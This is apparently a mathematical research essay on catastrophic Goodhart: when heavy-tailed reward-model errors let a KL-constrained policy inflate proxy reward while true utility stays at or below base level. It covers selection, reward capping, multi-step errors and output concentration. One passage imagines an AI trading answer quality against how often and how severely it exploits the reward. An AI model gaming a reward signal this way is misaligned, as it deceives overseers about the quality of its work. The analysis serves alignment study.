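The last column comes from the limit on expected reward within a KL budget, applied to V instead of U. If K(s) is now the log exponential moment of V minus its base average, every policy with a divergence of d nats satisfies

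E_π[V] − E₀[V] ≤ ( K(s) + d ) / s for every s > 0.

For small s, K(s)/s is close to zero. If d is tiny compared with s, the whole right-hand side is therefore small. This proves Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues, in which the change in a light-tailed V vanishes as the divergence does. If V is sub-Gaussian, K(s) is at most s²σ²/2 for some σ, and the best choice of s gives

E_π[V] − E₀[V] ≤ σ · √(2d).

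This is the earlier square-root bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, applied to V. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also gives a version for bounded rewards. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the success rate can change by at most √(d/2), or 27 percentage points at 0.15 nats and 1.2 points at 0.0003 nats.

These bounds hold for every policy with the given divergence, and the policies in the table change V by much less. At t = 1,000, the extreme answers make up one billionth of the base policy's output. Even if they were also the billionth with the highest V, their average V would be about 6.2. Producing them 1% of the time would raise the policy's average V by only 0.06.

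Theorem 2 limits increases in V if V is light-tailed, which here restricts only large positive values. To rule out a large fall, −V must be light-tailed too. If the values of V for the base policy's worst answers follow a power law, a policy with almost no divergence from the base policy can lower the average V without limit.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a procedure that picks the largest of N random draws with a small probability and otherwise picks one at random. We can adapt this into a policy that returns the highest-scoring of N base answers with probability 1/ln N and otherwise returns an ordinary base answer. Always choosing the best of N gives a divergence from the base policy of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, so the mixture's divergence stays below 1 nat for every N. If we count only the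 error, the mixture raises the average score in the running example by 9.7 points for N = 1 million and by 65 points for N = 1 billion.

### Theorem 3 and Corollary 1

Theorem 3 uses the previous section's method to extend the construction to a language model that generates one token at a time. The divergence between two distributions over answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the token-by-token policy also has a divergence of 0.15 nats at t = 1,000.

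Suppose the extreme answers are exactly those in which the model makes three unlikely choices, each with a base probability of 0.1%. The new policy raises the probability of the first choice to 1.1%. After the first choice, it makes the second with probability 91%, and after the second, it makes the third with probability 99.99%. It therefore behaves almost normally until the first unlikely choice and then nearly always makes the other two.

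Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. Suppose U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean and V is light-tailed. Then there is a sequence of policies along which the expected proxy reward grows without limit, the KL divergence shrinks to zero, and the expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

The corollary's bound on V holds whether or not the error is independent of V, because the distribution of V cannot change by more nats than the distribution of answers does.

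Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The term is used for claims of different strength. Zhang and colleagues use it when the proxy reward can diverge within a small KL budget, whatever happens to V. Corollary 1 adds that the true gain can vanish along such a sequence. It does not show that a particular optimization method makes the gain vanish, which would be a stronger claim.

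### Equally good policies with different true utilities

With a heavy-tailed error, the penalized objective has no upper limit, so no policy is optimal. Policies can reach the same high objective with very different values of V. In the next table, β is 1 and each policy raises the objective by 1,000 points. The extra error comes from errors above one million.

| Change in average V | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in objective |
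|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| +10 | 1,040 | 50.02 | 1,000 |
| −10 | 1,060 | 50.02 | 1,000 |

Moving the average of V by 10 points in either direction adds 50 nats of divergence. The second policy's better answers offset 10 points of this penalty, while the third policy's worse answers lose another 10 points. In both cases, a slightly larger error makes up the difference with almost no further divergence.

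Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the low-divergence policies as one family of high-performing policies among others, and say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both go to infinity, which could allow V to grow too.

Some objectives force the divergence towards zero. If the benefit from expected reward levels off, for example because the objective applies a sigmoid to it, a policy can get nearly all the benefit with nearly zero divergence. Every near-optimal policy must then stay close to the base policy, so a light-tailed V cannot rise by much.

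### Selecting high-scoring answers: Theorem 5

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues applies the threshold selection of their Theorem 6, which keeps only answers with U above t, to heavy-tailed errors. It makes the following assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, meaning that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1.

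The theorem concludes that the average V of the selected answers returns to the base policy's average as t grows.

True gain is lost mainly because a heavy tail is nearly flat over short distances. An answer with true utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. At t = 1,000 in the running example, an answer with v = 3 is (1,000/997)³ ≈ 1.009 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0, so selection hardly favours good answers over average ones. With an exponential error of rate 1, the answer with v = 3 would be about 20 times as likely to pass.

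The proof must show that unusual values of V do not invalidate this argument. It splits the possible values of V into four regions, using a function h(t) that grows without bound but much more slowly than t.

| Value of V | Why it does not move the average in the limit |
|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | Such values are rare, and selection makes them rarer |
| Between −h(t) and h(t) | The error's tail is almost flat here, so V keeps nearly its original distribution |
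| Between h(t) and t − h(t) | V and X must both be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error |
| Above t − h(t) | V must be very large by itself, which its lighter tail makes too rare |

In the third region, V can be almost as large as t, so the region's probability must be small even after multiplication by t. To show this, the proof uses the principle of a single big jump and the requirement that V's tail be lighter by more than a linear factor.

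If V is Gaussian, we can also calculate the true gain exactly. Integration by parts gives

true gain = −var V · d/dt ln P(U > t).

The true gain is proportional to how fast the logarithm of the tail of U falls at the threshold t. As t increases, this rate keeps growing for a Gaussian error and approaches r for an exponential error. For a tail that falls like 1/x³, the rate is about 3/t, which goes to zero. The next table compares the running example with a Gaussian error of the same mean and variance.

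| Threshold t | True gain, Pareto error | True gain, Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 4.97 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 56.3 |

Up to a threshold of 3, selection works slightly better with the Pareto error. Above 3, the true gain falls with the Pareto error but keeps rising with the other error, so a test at moderate selection would not reveal the difference.

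Kwa and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they ran their sampling simulation with heavy-tailed errors. Keeping the highest-scoring of N samples acts much like applying a threshold that rises with N. The utility had twice the error's standard deviation, except with the Lévy error, whose variance is infinite. With lognormal and Student t errors, the true utility peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six cases. In the sixth, which paired a t-distributed utility with a t-distributed error that had a somewhat heavier tail, it peaked at around 100,000 samples.

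El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a true utility spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error. In their plotted example, the error varies far less than the utility, yet strong selection still returns the average utility to its starting value. They also explain why score and utility can become negatively correlated among the selected answers. In the running example, errors above a given level exceed it by half that level on average. At t = 100, an answer with V = 0 is selected only if its error is at least 100, so its average score when selected is 150. For an answer with V = 2, the error only has to reach 98, and the average score is 149.

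Their numerical results for a lognormal error are more puzzling. The average utility rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level than before. They call this a "double descent", warn that the computations may be unreliable and leave a proof open. Theorem 5 covers this case and shows that the average eventually returns to the base value of ½, so the second rise, if it is real, is temporary.

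### Capping the reward

Theorem 5 also helps with the KL penalty. A natural way to choose among the policies is to replace U with min(U, n), for which an optimal tilt always exists, and then let the cap n grow. The weight that this tilt gives an answer can be written as an integral over thresholds:

exp(min(U, n)/β) = (1/β) · ∫ exp(u/β) · 1[U > u] du,

where the integral runs up to n, and 1[U > u] is 1 if U exceeds u and 0 otherwise. The capped tilt therefore behaves as if it first drew a threshold u at random and then sampled a base answer with U above it. The probability density of the threshold is proportional to exp(u/β) · P(U > u). With a heavy tail this product grows without limit, so for large n almost all thresholds lie close to n.

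Almost every answer then has U of at least n, and the divergence is about −ln P(U ≥ n), or 3 ln n, which grows without limit, as Kwa and colleagues expected. But under the assumptions of Theorem 5, the average V still returns to its base value, because it is an average over policies with ever higher thresholds.

We can calculate how fast this happens. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that a tilt changes the average of any second reward by its covariance, under the base policy, with the normalized weight. If the second reward is a Gaussian V, integration by parts turns this covariance into

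true gain = (var V/β) · P(U < n under the capped tilt).

The first factor is the full true gain of an uncapped tilt with a light-tailed error. The second is the share of answers below the cap. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Cap n | Share of answers at or above the cap | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in proxy reward | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 52% | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0.48 |
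| 20 | 84% | 8.6 | 27 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 97% | 13.8 | 147 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 20.7 | 1,497 | 0.003 |

The proxy reward in the table is the uncapped score.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose estimating such changes from base samples before any training. But with a cap of 100, the answers that make up 97% of the tilted policy occur about once in a million base samples. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them, and the estimate would depend mostly on the few highest-scoring answers in the sample.

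The result depends on what is capped. Suppose the error is capped at n but the true utility is not, so that the proxy reward is V + min(X, n). The tilt then reweights V and the capped error separately, and the true gain is var V/β for every n. In the running example with β = 1, the true gain stays at 1 as n grows, while the proxy reward and the divergence grow without limit.

The difference arises because a cap on the score removes any reward for improving an answer that has already reached it, whereas a better answer still scores higher if only the error is capped. Clipping the reward model's output caps the score. Only the error is capped when the flaw in the reward model is, for example, a length bonus with a fixed maximum.

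### The same test under a KL budget

If the divergence may not exceed a fixed budget, the true gain goes to zero as either kind of cap rises, because the β that meets the budget keeps growing. With a budget of 2 nats and a cap of one million, about 5% of answers from the best policy for the capped reward score near the cap, which uses up nearly the whole budget. This policy is the tilt with β of about 26,000, so a one-point difference in V has almost no effect on an answer's probability. The true gain is about 0.00004, compared with 2 if there were no error.

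This agrees with an informal argument by Kwa and colleagues. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severely. Making rare exploits more severe eventually requires a little more divergence, which the AI must offset by exploiting less often or lowering quality. When the expected reward is already large, lowering quality loses far less reward than exploiting less often. They therefore think a KL cap, or a penalty adjusted to hold the divergence near a target, is likely to leave the true utility at about its base level.

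The budget still does not force this outcome. A policy could use half of it to improve V and the other half to raise the error arbitrarily high. But for any particular high cap, that policy has a much lower expected reward than one that uses almost the whole budget to raise the error.

### When the error depends on the true utility

Theorem 5 assumes independence, and without it the true utility can fall far below the base level. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* sets this as an exercise and shows that even with an unbiased measurement, the selected answer can be worse than a random one.

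El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which average utility falls without limit as the selection threshold rises. Utility is at most zero, and the probability of lower values falls exponentially. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail exponent falls from 4 for the best answers towards 3 for the worst. As the threshold rises, extreme errors are therefore increasingly concentrated among very bad answers, and selection favours those answers. The same result holds for the capped tilt because it is a mixture of threshold policies.

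A small KL budget would prevent most of this damage. The utility has an exponential lower tail, so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can lower average utility by at most about 0.65 points.

### Infinite variance and infinite mean

A heavier power-law tail makes the proxy reward even easier to raise. If the error's tail is 1/x^1.5, its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. The construction with c = 10 and t = 1,000 then raises the average error by 30 points at a divergence of 0.05 nats, compared with 15 points at 0.15 nats in the running example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang exclude infinite variance because they measure Goodhart's law by a correlation, which is undefined when the variance is infinite, but Theorems 1, 3 and 5 do not need a finite variance.

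If the tail exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. The base policy then already has an infinite expected proxy reward, so Theorems 1 and 3 hold trivially. The penalized objective is infinite without any training, and it has the same value for many better or worse policies.

Selection and capping are still well defined because they do not use the expected uncapped reward. Theorem 5 requires a finite mean for V but not for X, and the true gain again goes to zero. In Kwa and colleagues' simulations with Lévy-distributed error, which has a tail exponent of ½, the true utility did not rise significantly above its starting level at any number of samples.

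### Heavy-tailed true utility

If V is also heavy-tailed, neither Theorem 2 nor Corollary 1 applies. A KL budget then limits neither the error nor the true utility, so a policy with almost no divergence could have a huge true gain, a huge average error or both. For example, if V has the tail 1/v⁵, applying the construction to V with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 raises its average by 12.5 points at a divergence of 0.0006 nats.

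We again need a method of choosing among policies to get a definite answer. For the next table, we select above a threshold t, with V and X independent. The error X still has tail 1/x³, and V has tail 1/v^a for v above 1.

| Tail exponent a of V | Average V among the selected answers as t grows |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | grows like 1.67t |
| 3 | grows like 0.75t |
| 3.5 | grows like 1.4√t |
| 4 | settles 1.33 points above the base average |
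| 5 | returns to the base average |

The row for 3.5 shows why Theorem 5 requires the utility's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. At t = 10,000, about 99% of the selected answers pass because of a large error. The remaining 1% have an average true utility of 14,000, which raises the overall average by about 140 points. Average utility can therefore still increase without limit when the utility's tail is only slightly lighter than the error's.

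El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a more pessimistic conclusion for this range. According to their theorem for two power laws, score and utility become negatively correlated among the selected answers whenever the error has the heavier tail. Their formula for exponents that differ by less than 2 contains a constant that they take to be positive. But the constant as printed is negative when the exponents differ by less than 1, which makes the correlation positive, consistent with the growing average in the table. Their conclusion holds for larger differences, though even then the average utility never falls below the base policy's if the error is independent.

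## Errors that add up over many steps

In the previous sections, each answer had a single error. Some rewards instead add up scores for many steps, such as the actions of an agent or the lines of a proof, and each score has its own error. If the step errors are Gaussian, raising every step's error a little increases the total with the least KL divergence. Producing one enormous error in a small fraction of answers takes less KL divergence if the step errors are subexponential.

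Let S = X₁ + … + Xₙ be the total error. Under the base policy, the n step errors are independent and have the same distribution.

### Cramér's theorem

The central limit theorem describes totals within a few standard deviations of the mean. Harald Cramér worked on insurance, where rarer totals matter, and in 1938 he published an estimate of their probabilities. The English translation is *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 2018).

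The theorem requires the exponential moment E[exp(sX)] to be finite for all s close enough to zero. For any level a above the mean of X, it gives

P(S ≥ na) ≈ exp(−n · I(a)), where I(a) is the supremum over s of sa − K(s).

Here K is the log of the exponential moment of the error in a single step, and the approximation leaves out factors that change much more slowly than the exponential.

The proof of the upper bound is short. For positive s, exp(s(S − na)) is at least 1 whenever S ≥ na, so the probability is at most the average of this quantity, which is exp(−n(sa − K(s))). Choosing the s that makes this smallest gives the bound. For the lower bound, Cramér reweighted the distribution of each term with Esscher's transform, which is the exponential tilt. When the tilt gives each term a mean of a, totals near na become typical, and the central limit theorem applies to the tilted terms.

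I(a) is also the KL divergence of that tilt from the original distribution. For an exponentially distributed error with mean 1, I(a) = a − 1 − ln a, so I(2) = 0.307. Over 100 steps, the estimated probability that the errors total at least 200 is exp(−30.7), or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, because the estimate omits a factor of roughly 1/25.

### What the steps look like when the total is large

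The conditional limit theorem, or Gibbs conditioning principle, describes the individual terms that make up such a total. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, summarize it for terms that satisfy Cramér's condition. Given a large total, the terms become independent in the limit, no term is excessively large compared with the others, and each follows a modified distribution that makes the total typical. This distribution is the tilt with the required mean.

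We can check this exactly when the errors are exponential. If 100 of them add up to 200, the probability that any given one exceeds 10 is (1 − 10/200)⁹⁹, or 0.0062. An exponential distribution with mean 2 gives 0.0067. The largest of the 100 errors averages 10.4, only about 5% of the total.

Subexponential terms behave differently. For a fixed number of steps and a large x,

P(S > x) ≈ n · P(X > x).

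The earlier definition of a subexponential error extends from two terms to n. Cline and Hsing (2022) point out in *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables* that the sum and the largest term then have comparable probabilities of exceeding x. Armendáriz and Loulakis prove that the other n − 1 terms keep their original distribution, while the largest behaves like a single error known to exceed x. With the tail 1/x³ from the previous section, 100 errors whose total is more than 1,000 above its mean typically include one error of about 1,500, while the other 99 still average 1.5.

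The heights and wealth of two people show the same contrast. Suppose heights are Gaussian with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, and two strangers' heights add up to 410 cm. Two heights of 205 cm are nearly a hundred million times as likely as one of 175 cm and one of 235 cm. For wealth, suppose one person in a million has more than $100 million, and the fraction of people with more than x dollars falls like 1/x^1.5 in the tail. Two strangers could together have more than $100 million because one of them does, with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, or because each has more than $50 million, with probability 8 × 10⁻¹².

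Even when the errors have a light tail, the excess may not spread over all the terms. The borderline error with density proportional to exp(−x)/(1 + x)³ is light-tailed, but its strongest tilt has a mean of only 1. If 100 such errors add up to 300, no tilt gives each of them a mean of 3. Conditioning on the exact total S gives the same distribution before and after tilting, because the tilting factor exp(sS) is constant once S is fixed. We can therefore start from the strongest tilt, which is subexponential. About 100 of the total then comes from ordinary draws from this tilt, and a single error supplies the other 200. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) uses the same change of distribution to estimate the tail of such sums.

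### Spreading a gain over a policy's steps

The weight exp(S/β) factors over the steps just as it did over utility and error, so the exponential tilt keeps the steps independent and tilts each one with the same strength. The divergence of the whole trajectory (the full sequence of steps) is the sum of the divergences at each step.

Suppose a policy with 100 Gaussian steps of variance 1 raises the expected total by 50. Raising each step by 0.5 requires 0.125 nats of KL divergence per step, or 12.5 in all. Raising one step by 50 requires 1,250 nats. Choosing that step at random in each trajectory reduces the divergence by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Making the large error rarer increases the divergence, because the error must be larger to keep the expected total at 50. A policy that raises one step by 5,000 in 1% of trajectories needs about 125,000 nats.

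For exponential steps with mean 1, the difference is smaller. Raising the total by 50 requires 9.5 nats if the policy spreads the rise evenly and 46 nats if it puts all of it in one step.

With the tail 1/x³, the policy can raise the expected total by changing a single step in a small fraction of trajectories. In one trajectory out of 300, it picks a step at random and draws that step's error from those above 10,000, which average 15,000. This raises the expected total by 50 at a divergence of about 0.05 nats. If the errors must exceed one million, the policy needs them in only one trajectory out of 30,000 for the same increase, and the divergence is below 0.001 nats. This is the earlier argument about a single draw, applied to one step of many.

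### Selecting a large total and raising its average

The theorems about large sums apply to selecting trajectories whose total exceeds a threshold. Optimization with a KL penalty or budget instead maximizes the expected total, which a few trajectories can raise while the rest stay unchanged.

Selection and tilting give similar results when the steps are Gaussian. Selecting only trajectories whose total is at least 50 above its mean raises the average total by 52, with a KL divergence of 15.1 nats. Tilting raises the average by 50, with a divergence of 12.5 nats. Both methods spread the increase over all the steps.

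With the tail 1/x³, the same selection has a divergence of about 7 nats and raises the average total by about 75. Nearly every selected trajectory contains one large error. But raising only the average, as in the example above, requires almost no divergence. So even when large totals are improbable, raising the average total can require little divergence.

A sum of a fixed number of subexponential errors is itself subexponential, so Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues applies to totals under the same conditions. The true gain from selection vanishes as the threshold rises, but with many steps this may happen only at extremely high thresholds.

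### The Weibull transition

Suppose that the step error has the tail exp(−x^q) with q below 1. Its variance is finite, so the central limit theorem applies to moderate totals. A total that exceeds its mean by x can arise from many small deviations or from one large error, or jump. The negative logarithms of the two probabilities are approximately

x² / (2n · var X) for many small deviations

x^q for one jump.

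They are equal when x^(2−q) = 2n · var X, so the crossing point grows like n^(1/(2−q)). For q = ½, the variance is 20, so with n = 10,000 steps they cross at x = 400,000^(2/3), or about 5,430.

According to Brosset, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables*, A. V. Nagaev had already worked out exact asymptotic formulas for these sums, and S. V. Nagaev extended them to a wider class of tails. Brosset and colleagues give an explicit formula at the transition itself, where part of the excess can come from a jump and the rest from small deviations. If the jump has size y, the combined cost is

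(x − y)² / (2n · var X) + y^q.

The next table minimizes this cost for q = ½ and n = 10,000.

| Excess of the total over its mean | Small deviations only (nats) | One jump only (nats) | Cheapest combination (nats) | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 31.6 | 2.5 | none |
| 3,000 | 22.5 | 54.8 | 22.5 | none |
| 5,130 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 65.8 | none, or 3,420 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 100 | 97.4 | 8,940 |
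| 100,000 | 25,000 | 316 | 316 | 99,700 |

The combination becomes more likely than no jump at an excess of 5,130, slightly before the simple crossing, and the jump then makes up two thirds of the excess. Intermediate jumps are less likely. At this total, a jump of 500 and the rest of the excess have a combined negative log-probability of 76 nats, which makes that split roughly 25,000 times less likely than no jump or a jump of 3,420. Jansen (2024), in *Large deviations for the maximum and reversed order statistics of Weibull-like variables*, finds the same scale and a negative log-probability that is non-convex in the size of the largest term. Her motivation is a physics model in which particles hop between sites and a single site can collect the excess.

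These estimates include only the leading terms. With 10,000 steps, a jump requires about 9 fewer nats because it can happen at any step. Near the transition, small deviations require about 15 fewer nats because the Weibull error is skewed. The two corrections largely cancel here, but their size shows that the formula is rough even for a long trajectory.

As the number of steps grows from 100 to 10,000, the transition rises from 5.3 to 11.5 standard deviations of the total, but the average excess per step at the transition falls from 2.4 to 0.5. Any fixed excess per step is therefore in the jump range once there are enough steps.

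Denisov and colleagues explain why the simple formula n · P(X > x) can fail even beyond the transition. The formula works only if many small steps are unlikely to produce the total and ordinary variation in the other steps makes little difference to how large the jump has to be. At an excess of 10,000, the sum of the other steps has a standard deviation of 447. When that sum is 1,000 more than usual, the jump can be 1,000 smaller, which makes it about 170 times as likely. Averaging over this variation makes the true probability about 12 times the formula's value. At an excess of one million, the difference is only about 3%.

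Power-law errors reach the jump range at smaller totals. For errors with variance 1 and a tail exponent α above 2, Armendáriz and Loulakis give a boundary just above √((α − 2) · n · ln n). For errors with tail 1/x³, rescaled to variance 1, the boundary at 10,000 steps is about three standard deviations of the total error.

The transition can hide the eventual loss of true gain. Suppose each of the 10,000 steps also has an independent Gaussian utility with variance 1, and selection keeps trajectories whose total reward is high enough. The formula for Gaussian utility in the previous section gives these results.

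| Excess of the threshold over the mean total | True gain, Weibull step errors | True gain, Gaussian step errors with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 193 |
| 6,000 | 77 | 287 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 477 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 47,600 |

Up to 4,000, the Weibull errors look similar to the Gaussian ones but somewhat worse. By 6,000, half the true gain has disappeared because most selected trajectories contain a jump, which weakens selection for utility in the other steps.

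### Whether adding or averaging errors helps

If n independent step errors each have log exponential moment K(s), their total has log exponential moment n · K(s), which is finite exactly when K(s) is. The critical penalty coefficient is therefore the same for any fixed number of steps. For exponential step errors with rate r, it is 1/r.

This changes if the policy also controls how many steps there are. Suppose the base policy stops with probability 1% after each step, and each step adds an exponential error with mean 1. The total error is then exponential with mean 100, so the critical coefficient is 100 instead of 1. Below that value, the policy can raise the objective without limit by taking more steps. If the number of steps has a power-law tail and the average step error is positive, the total error is heavy-tailed even when every step error is light-tailed.

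For a fixed number of steps n and a fixed total KL budget, summing light-tailed errors over the steps does help. The budget per step is smaller when n is larger, so each step needs only a weak tilt, and the effect of a weak tilt depends mainly on the variance. Suppose each of 10,000 steps has a standard Gaussian utility and an exponential error with mean 1. A total budget of 8 nats then gives a total true gain of 280, compared with 400 without error. With a single step and the same error distribution, the true gain could not exceed 1 under any budget.

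Averaging has a stronger effect if the n scores measure the same thing. Suppose n reward models score an answer with independent exponential errors of rate r, and the proxy reward is their average score. A tilt of strength s then tilts each error with strength s/n, so the critical coefficient falls from 1/r to 1/(nr). With r = 1 and β = 0.1, no optimal policy exists for a single reward model, but one does for 100. That policy raises the mean of a standard Gaussian utility by 10, while the average error rises only from 1 to 1.11. The increase in utility accounts for 50 of the policy's 50.6 nats of divergence.

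Averaging helps only if it reduces the error relative to the utility. Dividing a trajectory's total reward by its number of steps shrinks the utility too, so it only changes the units. Averaging over reward models also doesn't remove errors that all of them share, perhaps because they were trained on the same comparisons.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, their average is heavy-tailed as well, because

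E[exp(s · S/n)] = ( E[exp(sX/n)] )ⁿ,

and the right-hand side is infinite for every positive s. The next table shows how much averaging 100 errors increases the price of a rare reward error above 1,000, in nats per unit.

| Error | One error | Average of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 500 | 50,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 0.032 | 0.31 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

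Averaging multiplies the required KL divergence by about 100 for the first two errors, by 10 for the Weibull error and by less than 1.5 for the Pareto error. An average above 1,000 requires a single error of about 100,000, but with a power-law tail, producing such an error doesn't take much more KL divergence than producing one of 1,000.

The median of 101 independent Pareto errors would be safer, because it exceeds 1,000 only if at least 51 of them do. Raising its mean by making values near 1,000 more likely takes about 1 nat of KL divergence per unit of increase. But the median still has a power-law tail, so limiting the KL divergence does not limit how far its mean can rise.

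Samples of averaged errors can also be falsely reassuring. The average of 10,000 Weibull errors with exponent ½ has a standard deviation of 0.045 and looks close to Gaussian. The jumps dominate only when the average is about 0.5 above its mean, which has a probability of around 10⁻²⁵ under the base policy.

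## Finite output spaces and concentration on a few outputs

A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its reward error is never strictly heavy-tailed. The tail still determines the value of β below which the optimal policy concentrates on a few outputs.

### The finiteness objection

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) assume in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that outputs are token sequences of bounded length. The partition function Z is then a finite sum, so a unique optimal policy exists for every β. Every KL budget also limits the expected reward, so Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues does not apply.

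For the same reason, the guarantees for light-tailed errors do not apply in a finite output space. Theorems 4 and 6 assume that the true utility V has no upper bound, but V always has one when the space is finite. As β falls to zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring output regardless of the error's tail, and the expected true utility approaches that output's V.

The unique KL-regularized optimum over finitely many actions can still concentrate on a few of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives every action a positive probability and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions, but a positive probability can be negligible. In the earlier three-answer example, the mediocre answer A has a base probability of 90%, and the tilt at β = 0.1 reduces this to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

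### The random energy model

Suppose the base policy produces each of N outputs with equal probability, and each output's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution. The rewards are drawn once and stay fixed while the policy changes. This is the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida solved in 1981 as a simple model of disordered magnetic materials. An output corresponds to a configuration of the material, its reward to minus the energy, and β to the temperature.

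Derrida found that the model freezes at a critical temperature. A huge number of configurations with typical energies dominate above that temperature, and a few with extremely low energies dominate below it (*Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices*, 2026). Physicists also call this transition condensation, because a probability distribution that covered exponentially many configurations concentrates on far fewer (*The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems*, 2012).

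To find the critical value, we compare the many moderate outputs with the few best ones. On average, N · P(U > x) outputs have a reward above x. Jana and Rao, in *Large Deviations and Random Energy Models*, give a short proof that the actual numbers follow this average closely when N is large. Reward levels where the expected number of outputs is tiny are empty, and levels where it is large contain almost exactly the expected number. The largest reward is therefore close to the value x_max at which

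−ln P(U > x_max) = ln N.

If the rewards are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, about exp(ln N − x²/(2σ²)) outputs have a reward near x. The tilt gives each of them a weight of exp(x/β), so together they contribute

exp( ln N − x²/(2σ²) + x/β ).

This is largest at x = σ²/β. But outputs with that reward exist only if it is below x_max, which is about σ · √(2 ln N). The tilt therefore collapses at

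β = σ / √(2 ln N).

Above this value, the policy spreads over many outputs with rewards near σ²/β. Below it, no outputs have rewards that high, so the policy puts most of its probability on the few outputs with the highest rewards.

With exponential rewards of rate r, the contribution at reward x is exp(ln N + (1/β − r) · x). The exponent is linear in x, so the largest contribution comes from the lowest rewards if β is above 1/r and from the highest if β is below 1/r. The collapse point is therefore 1/r for every N, the same as the critical coefficient in an infinite space.

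With the Weibull tail exp(−x^q) and q below 1, the exponent is ln N − x^q + x/β. This curve bends upwards, so its maximum is always at one end of the range. It equals ln N at x = 0 and x_max/β at the top, where x_max = (ln N)^(1/q). The best output therefore takes over when β falls below x_max / ln N, or

(ln N)^(1/q − 1).

Bouchaud and Mézard (1997) derive the same value by this comparison in *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics*. For the Pareto tail x^(−a), the largest reward is about N^(1/a), so the collapse point is about N^(1/a) / ln N.

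### How the collapse point changes with N

The next table gives the values of these formulas at ln N = 1,000, or N ≈ 10⁴³⁴. This corresponds to a 500-token answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −2. The last column shows the effect of doubling the answer's length.

| Distribution of U | Largest reward, ln N = 1,000 | Collapse point, ln N = 1,000 | Collapse point, ln N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
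| Standard Gaussian | 44.7 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Lognormal | about 10¹⁹ | about 10¹⁶ | about 10²⁴ |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 6 × 10¹⁴⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴¹ | 2 × 10²⁸⁶ |

The boundary between light and heavy tails still matters in finite spaces because, as N grows, the collapse point shrinks for Gaussian rewards, stays fixed for exponential ones and grows for heavy-tailed ones. At any fixed β, a large enough space therefore prevents the collapse if the tail is Gaussian and guarantees it if the tail is heavy.

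A real reward model is unlikely to follow a power law far enough to produce the Pareto values. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a reward model that uses this format could not represent a reward of 10¹⁴⁴. The lognormal maximum also seems implausible, since under the Bradley–Terry model a lead of only 10 points means odds of 22,000 to 1 that the higher-scoring output is preferred.

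The table also assumes that the distribution of rewards stays the same as answers get longer. If the reward is a sum over n steps, its standard deviation grows like √n while ln N grows like n, so the Gaussian collapse point does not depend on length. If each step adds 1 to the variance and 2 nats to ln N, the collapse point is 0.5. Angeletti, Bertin and Abry (2013), in *On the existence of a glass transition in a Random Energy Model*, study such sums and find that, in general, the tilt collapses when its KL divergence, calculated as if the space were infinite, reaches ln N. This is the largest divergence possible on a space of N equally likely outputs, and a policy reaches it by always producing the same output.

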